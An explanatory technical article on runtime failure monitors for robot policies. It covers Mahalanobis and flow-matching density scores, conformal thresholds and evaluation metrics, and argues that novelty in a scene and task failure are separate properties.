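# Novelty and failure in robot policies: benign distribution shift and in-distribution failures

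## How a robot monitor scores familiarity

A robot policy is a neural network trained to control a robot. It takes in camera images and the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper opening) and outputs actions. Most of the policies discussed here come from imitation learning, in which people steer a robot through a task many times and the network learns to reproduce what they did. A runtime monitor is a second, usually smaller program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong, so that a person can take over or the robot can stop. Many monitors score familiarity by comparing the policy's internal features at each moment with features from demonstrations or successful runs, and they raise the alarm when the match is poor. Whether a poor match means failure depends on what exactly the monitor measures.

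### One attempt at folding a towel

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on a two-armed robot that folds a red towel. Both arms fold the flat towel along its short side, the right arm makes a second fold along the long side, and the robot then pushes the towel to the bottom right corner of the table. Each run of the policy on the task is called a rollout. A rollout succeeds if the folded towel reaches the corner within the time limit and fails otherwise.

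At each planning step, an image encoder (a standard vision network that the team trained jointly with the policy) turns the camera images into a list of numbers. Adding the robot's state to the end of the list gives a vector of 4,176 numbers, called the embedding, which contains all the information the policy has at that moment. The policy uses the embedding to compute 320 numbers that encode an action chunk, a short sequence of planned actions. The robot carries out only the first part of the chunk, then the cycle repeats with new images until the rollout ends. When an experimenter tugged the towel out of place after the first fold, the next embeddings reflected its new position, so the next chunks could correct for it.

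The policy generates each chunk of actions by refining random noise, so one rollout can fail and another succeed from the same start. With a flat towel and no disturbance, 48 of 50 rollouts succeeded.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are larger policies that also take a written instruction. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitored two VLAs in *VLA-FAIL*, the larger of which has 3.6 billion parameters. Their monitor uses features from later in the network, in the last layer before the actions, but the cycle of observing, planning a chunk and replanning is the same.

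### Why monitors learn from successes

The most direct way to build a monitor, which some groups use, is to train a classifier to tell failed rollouts from successful ones, but failures are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that causing them on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings. Even for a test set, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, had to induce 230 of their 320 failed rollouts on surgical tasks, using methods such as forcing the gripper open, dragging tissue aside and overlaying blood droplets on the camera image.

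Failures also vary too much to list. Xu and colleagues show a single policy failing in several ways at a simple task, putting a square nut on a peg. In some rollouts the nut slipped out of the gripper, early or late. In others it ended up tilted on the peg, in different directions. In another the robot never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the rest. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, call a full list infeasible in open-world settings. Successes are already available, because the policy is trained on successful demonstrations and any reasonably good policy soon produces more. So the usual monitor learns what success looks like and measures the distance from it.

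### Two density scores

A density score rises as an embedding becomes less likely under a model of some reference data. An embedding that is unlikely under the reference distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to it. Each score needs a named reference dataset, because an embedding can be unlikely among the training demonstrations but common among the policy's own successful rollouts.

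The simpler score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Take the embeddings $x$ of all the training data and compute their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new embedding is

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\lambda I$ adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix inverts cleanly. With a single feature and $\lambda$ near zero, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the covariance matters a good deal. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but the first scores about 1 and the second scores 20, because the two features almost never move in opposite directions. If the embeddings follow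 a Gaussian distribution, $d^2$ equals minus twice the log density, up to a constant.

Seligmann and colleagues compute this distance separately for each position in the action chunk and keep the largest value. Their VLAs generate actions starting from random noise, which would affect the features, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample to ensure that differences in the score come only from the observation.

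A mean and a covariance describe a single ellipsoidal cloud, but real embeddings may form several clusters or a curved band. The second score, which Xu and colleagues call logpZO, doesn't assume a particular shape. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another.

1. Pair embeddings $x$ from the demonstrations with random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian. Train a network $f$ so that at any point $x_s = x + s(\epsilon - x)$ on the line between them, with $s$ running from 0 to 1, its output $f(x_s, s)$ approximates the direction $\epsilon - x$.
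2. For a new embedding, estimate the matching noise in one step: $\hat\epsilon = x + f(x, 0)$.
3. Take the squared norm $\|\hat\epsilon\|^2$ as the score. Gaussian density falls off as $\exp(-\|\hat\epsilon\|^2/2)$, so a large norm means unlikely noise, and by extension an unlikely embedding.

The one-step estimate in the second line changes what the number measures. Standard flow matching draws the noise independently of the embedding, so at $s=0$ the best available guess at $\epsilon - x$ is its average, $-x$. A perfectly trained network would therefore send every training embedding to zero, and the score is really the size of the network's miss. The miss tends to grow where the network had no training data, which is why the score can still track novelty, though it is not a density in the strict sense. (Following the flow from $s=0$ to $s=1$ in many small steps would instead carry familiar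 embeddings to ordinary Gaussian noise.)

Huang and colleagues apply the same squared norm to a model that also takes the preceding images and commanded actions as input, so a high score indicates an unexpected change rather than an unusual image. Seligmann and colleagues compared the two basic scores, logpZO and the Mahalanobis distance, on the same VLA features. They found that logpZO was no better on average, even though it requires its own network.

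### From a score to an alarm

Neither score has a natural cut-off. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets one using only the ranks of the scores, so it requires no assumption about how they are distributed.

Huang and colleagues give the plainest example. They ran their surgical policy until they had $N = 19$ successful rollouts that had played no part in training the score. From each rollout they kept the highest score it ever reached, because a single crossing at any moment counts as an alarm. They sorted the 19 peaks and chose a tolerated false alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5%. The conformal threshold is the peak at rank

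$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19,$$

which here is the largest of them. The reasoning takes one line. If a new successful rollout comes from the same process as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, and the chance that it comes out on top is one in 20.

With $N$ calibration rollouts, $\alpha$ also cannot go below $1/(N+1)$. Römer and colleagues calibrate each of their two real-robot tasks on 10 rollouts, so the lowest possible $\alpha$ is 1/11, or about 9%.

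A flat threshold has a weakness. Scores rise and fall over the course of a task, and Römer and colleagues observe that they are often lowest at the start. A line high enough for the hardest phase may let a failure in an easy phase pass underneath. The alternative is a threshold that varies over time, a construction that statisticians led by Jacopo Diquigiovanni set out in *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). It splits the successful rollouts in two. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step $t$ and a width profile $s_t$, which can be constant or can widen where scores usually scatter. For each rollout in the second group, one finds its largest deviation from the average,

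$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|\text{score}_{i,t} - \mu_t|}{s_t},$$

and picks a value $k$ from the sorted deviations by the same ranking rule as before. The threshold at time $t$ is then $\mu_t + k\,s_t$. The guarantee holds whatever width profile the first group suggests; a poor choice only makes the band needlessly wide. For the towel, Xu and colleagues used 7 successful rollouts for the average and 23 for the width.

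This method works because it uses the maximum over time. Taking the 95th percentile of the scores at each time step separately would give every step its own chance of a false alarm, and those chances accumulate. Römer and colleagues tried all three thresholds in a monitor that combines an embedding score with a measure of action uncertainty. With the flat threshold, the monitor caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms on 13% of successes. With the band, it caught 72% with false alarms on 16%, and with the step-by-step threshold, it caught 91% with false alarms on 35%. Most of these rollouts took place in altered scenes, where no conformal bound applies. The step-by-step threshold has no guarantee in any scene, but it scored best on the team's preferred measure, which rewards early alarms. Seligmann and colleagues kept the flat threshold because some of their tasks vary so much in length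 that the same time step can fall in different phases of different rollouts.

What the flat threshold and the band guarantee is this. For a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts,

$$P(\text{score}_t > \text{threshold}_t \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

Even under familiar conditions, the bound on the false alarm rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can be higher. With 19 rollouts and the largest peak as threshold, the chance that the monitor's true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about one in seven. The bound also holds only with the exact ranking rule. Rolland and colleagues use an ordinary percentile of the calibration scores instead, so they describe their level as approximate.

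Calibration uses no failed rollouts, so the bound on false alarms doesn't constrain how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. In the surgical experiments, detectors that all went through the same calibration had false alarm rates between 0 and 7.5%, but the share of failures they caught ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing a detection rate would also require failed rollouts for calibration, and the method was designed to avoid needing them.

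### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 6 scores nine rollouts, each limited to 100 steps. The five successful rollouts have peak scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The four failed rollouts have peak scores of 4.5, 7, 10 and 12. Those that peak at 7, 10 and 12 first cross the threshold at steps 70, 50 and 30, respectively.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate) | Share of failed rollouts with an alarm | 3/4 = 75% |
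| False alarm rate (one minus the true negative rate) | Share of successful rollouts with an alarm | 1/5 = 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the detection rate and one minus the false alarm rate | (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Detection time | Average time of the first alarm in the failures caught, as a share of the time limit | 0.50 |

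Balanced accuracy is useful because failures can be rare. On the undisturbed towel task, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 96% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. In the example, the failure has the higher peak in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a failure and a success. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks rollouts no better than chance. AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so it can be high even for a monitor whose actual threshold is poorly chosen.

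Detection time needs the most care because research groups count it differently. The table follows Römer and colleagues, who average only over failures that the monitor caught. Seligmann and colleagues count each missed failure as taking the full length of the rollout, which would raise the example's detection time from 0.50 to 0.625. Either way, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every rollout would get a perfect time, so detection time means little without the false alarm rate. An early alarm also doesn't necessarily come before the decisive error. An alarm counts as failure prediction if it comes before that error and as failure detection if it comes at or after it. Huang and colleagues had annotators mark when each failure began and credited only alarms from that point on. By that measure, their best detector raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure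 began.

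## Novelty and failure as separate properties

A density score measures novelty, which is defined by how an observation relates to a reference distribution, independently of the task. The same observation can therefore become familiar when the reference data change. If the score is computed on embeddings, it also depends on the policy's encoder, which may give nearly the same embedding to two scenes that look different to a person.

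Failure depends on the policy, the task and the time limit. A towel neatly folded in the bottom right corner is a success only because the task asks for that corner. A fold that takes 70 seconds succeeds under a 90-second limit and fails under a 60-second one, even if the camera images are the same.

The choice of policy can matter just as much. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, tested two versions of the VLA $\pi_0$ on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks in seven ways without changing their goals. When the camera was moved, the original version succeeded in 15.8% of rollouts, while a version the team had retrained to generate actions by a different method succeeded in 61.7%. Neither version had trained on the altered tasks, and their success rates on the unaltered tasks were nearly equal, at 94.2% and 94.3%.

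### Four cases

Since novelty and failure are separate, a rollout can combine them in four ways.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar start | The robot folds a flat red towel and pushes it to the corner | The robot fails to build a block tower from a standard arrangement of blocks |
| Novel start | The robot wipes up a spill with a green towel, having trained only with white and grey ones | The robot botches the first fold of a crumpled towel that has an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it |

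The three towel examples come from Xu and colleagues. Their policy usually failed with the green towel but sometimes succeeded, so the same novelty led to both outcomes. The block tower comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 25 successful and 25 failed rollouts on a real robot, all from standard block arrangements. The even split was probably chosen, so it doesn't indicate how often the robot fails, but the failed rollouts show that failures can happen in ordinary scenes. Zhang and colleagues list contact slip, blocked camera views and accumulating control errors as common causes of failure in ordinary setups.

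*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of another VLA, applies this distinction to monitoring, noting that an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may precede a failure.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

Much of the confusion between novelty and failure comes from the term "in-distribution" (ID), which roboticists use for at least three different things:

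- The starting conditions match training. The table, camera, objects and range of positions come from the same setup as the training data.
- The current observation resembles the demonstrations. The Mahalanobis distance that Seligmann and colleagues use measures this.
- The current embedding resembles those of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues fit their monitor to a few such rollouts.

Xu and colleagues use "ID" for familiar starts when they describe their experiments and for the scores of successful rollouts when they describe their threshold. These meanings differ when something changes during a rollout. In their simulated tests, the team raised the camera by 10 cm partway through and counted the rollouts as OOD, although the starting conditions matched training. When a person tugged the towel out of place mid-task, the team counted the rollout as ID because some demonstrations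 included a similar recovery, not because of how the rollout began.

Three harder cases show how much the choice of meaning matters.

| Case | Do the starting conditions match training? | Does the observation resemble the demonstrations? | Does the embedding resemble successful rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block dropped in a known scene | Yes | Until the drop; afterwards only if the demonstrators also dropped blocks and recovered | Until the drop; afterwards only if the policy has recovered from such a drop before |
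| A rare starting pose | Yes, if the training setup can produce it | Weakly, through a few demonstrations | Possibly not, if no reference rollout began there |
| A slippery object that looks normal | Only if such objects occurred in the training setup | Until it slips | Until it slips |

The crumpled towel is close to being a rare starting pose, since fewer than about 15% of the demonstrations included one. Rarer poses can easily be missing from the reference data. Suppose a pose occurs in one start out of 100, and the reference set holds 30 successful rollouts, as many as Xu and colleagues used to calibrate the towel task. Even if the policy always succeeds from that pose, the chance that none of the 30 began there is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. If the policy often fails from it, the chance is higher. The monitor could then raise an alarm over a pose that the policy learned from its demonstrations.

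If the slippery object looks normal and the robot's joints move normally, no score computed from the images and joint positions can distinguish it from an ordinary object before it starts to slip. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or sound sensors to speed up detection, and a touch sensor might detect the slip earlier than a camera.

An in-distribution failure is a failed rollout whose starting conditions were drawn from the same setup as the training data, regardless of what the robot encountered later. The dropped block is an example. The slippery object is one only if the training setup included objects like it, which an operator watching the camera feed may have no way of knowing.

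### The argument that every failure is out-of-distribution

If failures can begin in familiar conditions, why do so many groups treat failure detection as OOD detection? Xu and colleagues give the usual reason in one sentence: the training data consist of successful trajectories, which makes failed trajectories OOD. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in a rollout. Spelled out, together with the extra step that a monitor relies on, the argument goes like this:

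1. The reference data contain only successful trajectories.
2. The process that produced those data therefore never yields a failed trajectory.
3. Anything that a distribution never yields is OOD with respect to it.
4. So every failed trajectory is OOD.
5. If a trajectory is OOD, at least one embedding along the way is OOD.
6. So a density score on single embeddings can, in principle, catch every failure.

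The argument up to step 4 is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. A trajectory can't be OOD merely because it is absent from the data, since every new success is absent too. In high-dimensional data such as images, new samples from the same source almost never fall inside the smallest convex region that contains the training samples. The outcome is what separates every failed trajectory from every successful one, and nobody knows it until the rollout ends.

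Step 5 is false. Imagine a robot that sorts identical-looking parts. Parts from the left tray belong in the left bin, and parts from the right tray belong in the right bin. In half of the reference rollouts the robot picks from the left and places on the left, and in the other half it does both on the right. Now it picks a part from the left tray and drops it in the right bin. If $x_1$ is the embedding at the tray and $x_2$ the embedding at the bin, then among the reference rollouts

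$$P(x_1 = \text{left}) = P(x_2 = \text{right}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{but}\quad P(x_1 = \text{left},\ x_2 = \text{right}) = 0.$$

The rollout has failed and its combination of embeddings is new, but each embedding is individually as common as any other. A monitor that scores one embedding at a time therefore cannot detect the failure.

A monitor with a longer memory could catch this mistake. Xu and colleagues gave their scores only the two latest observation steps to avoid overfitting to past trajectories, and they name the lack of longer sequences as a limitation. But memory only helps once the history has become unusual. If a robot hovers over a block until time runs out, its hovering looks normal until it has lasted longer than in any success. With the slippery object, the entire history up to the slip matches successful rollouts. The completed trajectory will be OOD, but the monitor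 has only the part so far to go on, which is not OOD.

Many failures produce unusual embeddings. Xu and colleagues' score jumped when the square nut slipped from the gripper and when two robot arms dropped a hammer while passing it between them. Density scores catch failures because of this tendency. Researchers have to measure it for each policy and task, because training data that contain only successes don't guarantee it.

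Novelty doesn't reliably indicate failure either. When a score crosses a conformal threshold, one can conclude at most that the rollout probably didn't come from the same distribution as the calibration successes. A robot that wipes up the spill with a green towel would be outside that distribution and still have succeeded. Xu and colleagues, however, write that high scores indicate a trajectory is "OOD (i.e., a failure)".

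### Flagging wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who build monitors for image classifiers have run into the same problem. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should flag wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\Omega(x)$ the true label of input $x$. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly,

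$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and out-of-model-scope detection as the task of flagging everything outside that set. The scope belongs to a particular model. A retrained network will usually have a different scope, even if its training data haven't changed.

They argue, in part, that OOD has no clear boundary. They brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. To call brightened images OOD, someone has to choose the factor at which they become so, and at a factor of 2 the network still classifies four out of five correctly. Judging whether a prediction is correct requires no such choice, only the true label.

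Their main experiment tests how much a perfect OOD detector would achieve. They took three datasets as the familiar data: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (pictures of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets:

- three with classes that the network had never learned;
- three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images;
- three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations computed to make the network err.

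With two network architectures, this gave 54 combinations. Because the team knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged every OOD image and no others. They then compared its alarms with the network's errors.

On the sets with new classes, the perfect detector's median detection rate was below 93%, even though the network can't be right about a class it never learned. On the altered images and the attacks, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

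The errors it missed were all mistakes on familiar images, and their share depends heavily on how common novel images are. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, report accuracies between 73% and 93% for such networks on the same three test sets. If the most accurate network sees 100 familiar images and 100 images of new classes, it makes about 7 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the others. A perfect OOD detector would flag 100 of those 107 errors, or 93%. But if only one image in 100 is novel, the network makes about 7 errors on the 99 familiar images and 1 on the novel one, and the same detector flags only about 13% of the errors. A robot that spends nearly all its time in familiar conditions is closer to this second case.

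Errors on familiar inputs have more than one source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, so that the model never learns it. Engineers can also cause such errors by choosing the training settings with the best overall score, if those settings leave one sign unlearned.

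Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and found that which ones looked better depended on whether the target was the network's errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's features of the training images and flags anything that falls outside, clearly had the highest detection rate for errors but not for OOD images. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified, which for one network on CIFAR10 were only 127 of 50,000. Across all 54 combinations, the average detection rate rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it supports building a robot monitor's reference set from successful rollouts rather than from everything the robot has done.

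Out-of-model-scope detection, however, sets a different target for existing kinds of detectors. According to Guérin and colleagues, both fields use the same methods and differ only in how they evaluate them. No monitor has access to $\Omega(x)$ while the system is running, so it still has to infer errors from indirect signs, which may include novelty.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, build on the distinction in a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. They reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input, and call any method that uses the model's internal features or outputs an out-of-model-scope monitor. By that definition, the density scores used on robot policies are out-of-model-scope monitors, because they use the policy's features.

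Their results show that an OOD monitor may be poor at detecting errors. The runway detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The team's OOD monitor, which checks four simple properties such as brightness and saturation, rejected 20% of the images with errors and 19% of those without, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random. A box monitor on internal features did better, rejecting 20% of the images with errors and 8% of those without.

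The team then added mild random noise to the images, and the detector's error rate rose to 32%. The OOD monitor now caught every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image, including almost all of the 68% that the detector still handled correctly. The box monitor caught 12% of the errors and rejected 17% of the correct images, which is worse than chance. (These percentages are recalculated from the team's figures, which they give as shares of all images.)

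The term "out-of-model-scope" already has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an input when the features that the task depends on are missing from the model's internal representation. The paper's monitor checks for 34 of 512 feature directions and reaches an AUROC of 0.96 at separating images that contain the runway from images cropped so that all four runway corners lie outside the frame. The model also makes large errors on some images where the runway is present, which raise its average error to 4.4 pixels against a median of 1.9, but the AUROC doesn't measure how well the monitor flags those images.

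### From one prediction to a whole task

A classifier outputs one label per image, and anyone with the true label can check it immediately. A robot policy outputs a long series of actions, most of which have no single right answer. For example, a robot can grasp a towel in many acceptable places. It can also make a poor grasp, let go, try again and still finish in time. A bad action therefore doesn't mean the policy has failed, which can be determined only at the end of the rollout.

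The nearest equivalent of model scope for a robot is the probability of success from the current state,

$$q_t = P(\text{success within the time limit} \mid \text{state at time } t),$$

where the state includes things that the cameras can't capture, such as friction. For the flat towel, 48 successes in 50 rollouts put $q_0$ at about 0.96. Most people would say that such a start lies within the policy's scope, yet about one rollout in 25 still fails. Since the policy's actions are partly random, even perfect knowledge of the starting state might not reveal which one.

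Someone now has to decide how low $q_t$ may fall before the robot is out of scope, which brings back some of the vagueness that Guérin and colleagues wanted to remove. They consider a similar rule for classifiers, under which a set of images counts as OOD if accuracy on it drops below a chosen level, but set it aside because it applies to sets and not to single images. For robots, the rule is useful for describing a change of conditions. A benign shift is one that leaves the policy's success rate within a stated tolerance, however new the scene looks.

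The policy's actions also determine what it observes next. A slightly crooked grasp can lead to an odd view of the object, which can lead to a worse action and an even odder view. In a rollout like this, novelty results from the failure rather than causing it. The novelty makes the failure easier to detect, but it may appear after the decisive error.

Novelty can also be temporary. Römer and colleagues note that recent policies often cope with brief or mild out-of-distribution situations, so their method combines scores from a sliding window of recent steps instead of reacting to a single one. Zhang and colleagues require their signal to stay above its threshold for several consecutive planning steps. Both rules reduce false alarms from brief disturbances but slow the response. A lasting harmless change, such as a green towel, can still trigger either rule.

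False alarms also do more harm in a closed loop. Rejecting a classifier's output discards one prediction, whereas stopping a robot may leave it holding an object halfway through a task until a person arrives. Zhang and colleagues call human takeovers "unnecessary and disruptive" when the policy is coping with an unfamiliar scene. They therefore label each rollout only by its final outcome, regardless of how unusual the scene was.

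The paper's own signal, which checks the consistency of the policy's action generation, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on simulated rollouts pooled from the original tasks and all seven kinds of alteration. An existing method on the original $\pi_0$ reached 0.84. But outcome labels don't fully separate failure from novelty in a pool like this, because the retrained policy's success rate ranged from 39% when the robot started in an altered position to 94% on the original tasks. A score that only detected the alteration would therefore also rank many failures above successes.

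## Why a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene

A brighter lamp or an extra mug on the table can make a scene look new without making the task harder for the robot.

### When a shift counts as benign

Let $p_0$ be the probability that a rollout fails under familiar conditions, and $p_1$ the probability that it fails after the change. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the shift is benign if

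$$p_1 \le p_0 + \varepsilon.$$

Both probabilities are averages over starting positions and the randomness in the policy's actions, so a single rollout can still fail under a benign shift or succeed under a harmful one.

The definition comes from work on classifiers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises a model's expected loss by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. If a failed rollout has a loss of 1 and a successful one a loss of 0, the expected loss is the failure probability. Their test for a harmful shift has three steps:

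1. From rollouts in familiar conditions, compute an upper bound $U$ that lies above $p_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.
2. After each rollout $t$ in the new conditions, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on $p_1$. The chance that $L_t$ ever exceeds $p_1$, however long the test runs, must be at most $\delta/2$.
3. Give a warning as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the shift is benign and both bounds hold, then $L_t \le p_1 \le p_0 + \varepsilon \le U + \varepsilon$, so the test gives no warning. It can give a false warning only if one of the bounds fails, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. An ordinary confidence interval, recalculated after every rollout, would not work for step 2, because its errors accumulate like those of a step-by-step alarm threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in a simulation that the actual error rate of such an interval soon exceeded the nominal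 10%.

The test requires the outcome of each rollout, so it can't warn about the one in progress. It also requires many rollouts. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, it takes about 600 familiar rollouts to place $U$ within 5 percentage points of the observed failure rate at 95% confidence. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses need fewer. But after 20 successes in 20 rollouts, the failure rate could still be nearly 14% at the same confidence level. Large increases in risk are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of a related test falls as the increase grows.

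Whether a shift counts as benign can depend on the tolerance chosen. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of altered tasks, found that changes in lighting raised the failure rate of the VLA $\pi_0$ from 5.8% to 20.4%. This 14.6-point rise is benign at a tolerance of 15 points but harmful at 10. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, $p_1 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,p_0$. By that standard the lighting changes look worse, since failures became 3.5 times as common.

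How a change looks to a person is a poor guide to whether it will harm a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits with blur, a zigzag line or a small displacement. The displacement arguably looks mildest, but it was the only change that consistently harmed their network. A change that leaves the task the same is not necessarily benign either. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added objects that the instruction did not mention and that did not block the robot's usual path, but they still reran the policy in every altered scene because its actions might differ.

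Since the definition has no lower limit, a change that improves the policy's performance also counts as benign. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 rollouts with normal images, 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image, and all 100 with rescaled colours. A gain of 43 points from rescaled colours is hard to believe. Every run used the same random seed, and something other than colour may have differed between the runs.

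### Actions that stay the same

If a change affects only the camera image and the policy still outputs the same actions, the robot and the objects move as they would have without the change. The probability of failure therefore stays the same, even if the embedding changes.

A change in lighting may leave a policy's actions nearly the same when the robot has a camera on its wrist. Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames for three policies that had coped well with altered lighting. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but the policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts when only the fixed camera was black. The team suggests that lighting mainly alters the fixed camera's view, while the close-up view from the wrist stays fairly stable. Results from two versions of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT support this explanation. Under altered lighting,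 the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts, compared with 68.2% for a version trained without one. However, these success rates don't directly show that the actions stayed the same.

A policy that repeats its old actions succeeds only if those actions are still right. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Its actions there barely depended on the wording, so rephrasing the instruction would do no harm. But when the team asked for a different item in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. When told to fetch the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

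Objects in the scene show the same pattern. Adding objects only slightly lowered the success of $\pi_0$ and four other policies, but moving the target object lowered it a lot. The team concluded that the policies had partly memorised where targets usually are. Added objects can also cause failures when they are in the way. In one case, the arm hit an added object because the policy did not turn the arm to avoid it.

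### Errors that feedback corrects

More often, a change in the scene alters the actions a little. Because the policy replans after every few actions, later actions can make up for earlier ones. A toy model shows how far this can go. Let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from the correct position after $t$ planning steps. Suppose each step removes a fraction $k$ of the error, while the altered image adds a new error $b$:

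$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b.$$

The error settles at $b/k$. If the image adds 2 mm of error per step and the policy corrects half the error each step, the gripper ends up about 4 mm off. With no correction, it would be 40 mm off after 20 steps.

Feedback can correct an error only if the error shows up in what the policy observes. Fei and colleagues give examples of rollouts in which a moved camera made the policy misjudge where the target was. If the policy judges from every new image that a cup is 30 mm to the left of its true position, replanning will keep steering the gripper to the wrong place.

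The policy must also respond correctly to the error it observes. When Fei and colleagues altered the arm's starting joint angles, the success rate of $\pi_0$ fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Its cameras and joint readings still worked, so a likely reason is that it had never learned to recover from those poses. A newer policy, *ΔWAM* (2026), succeeds in 96.2% of rollouts with altered starting poses, so most of these poses are recoverable.

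Feedback can also fail partway through a task. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes rollouts in which OpenVLA moved on to lifting and carrying before the gripper had secured the object, and others in which it kept repeating a correction that had no effect.

### Errors that the task tolerates

Whether the remaining 4 mm matters depends on the task. An error that size is harmless when placing a bowl that can land anywhere within 30 mm of the middle of a plate, but too large when fitting a nut over a peg with 2 mm to spare. In the toy model, the robot succeeds if $b/k$ is smaller than the task's margin $m$. If the policy's actions don't change, $b = 0$ and the margin doesn't matter.

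A single shift can be benign for one step of a task and harmful for the next because the steps have different margins for error. A robot might grasp the nut's handle 4 mm off-centre without trouble and then fail to get the nut over the peg. An alarm during the grasp would correctly predict that failure, even though nothing had gone wrong yet.

### How often novelty is harmless

Zhu and colleagues counted how often OpenVLA succeeds in altered scenes. They used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, the part of the LIBERO benchmark that varies where objects are. They altered each task in seven ways and ran 20 rollouts of each altered version, choosing the starting conditions without looking at the outcomes. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 rollouts, or 53.6%.

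The team also trained a classifier to label each start as familiar or OOD from the policy's features of the first image and the instruction. In their full system, this label feeds a separate failure predictor. Unlike a density score, the classifier learned from both familiar and OOD examples. On tasks left out of its training, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of familiar starts as OOD.

| Change | Starts flagged as OOD | Rollouts that failed |
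|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 100% | 77.5% |
| Object layout | 61% | 27.5% |
| Other five changes | Robot's starting pose 93.5%, background 91%, image noise 89%, instruction 85%, lighting 72.5% | 43.9% on average |
| All seven | 84.6% | 46.4% |

Camera changes had the highest rates of both flags and failures, and layout changes had the lowest of both. The relationship is much weaker for individual rollouts. The classifier flagged 604 of the 649 failures but also 580 of the 751 successes. Flagged rollouts failed 51% of the time and unflagged ones 21% of the time, so a flag is evidence that a rollout is more likely to fail. But a robot that stopped at every flag would interrupt almost as many successful rollouts as failing ones.

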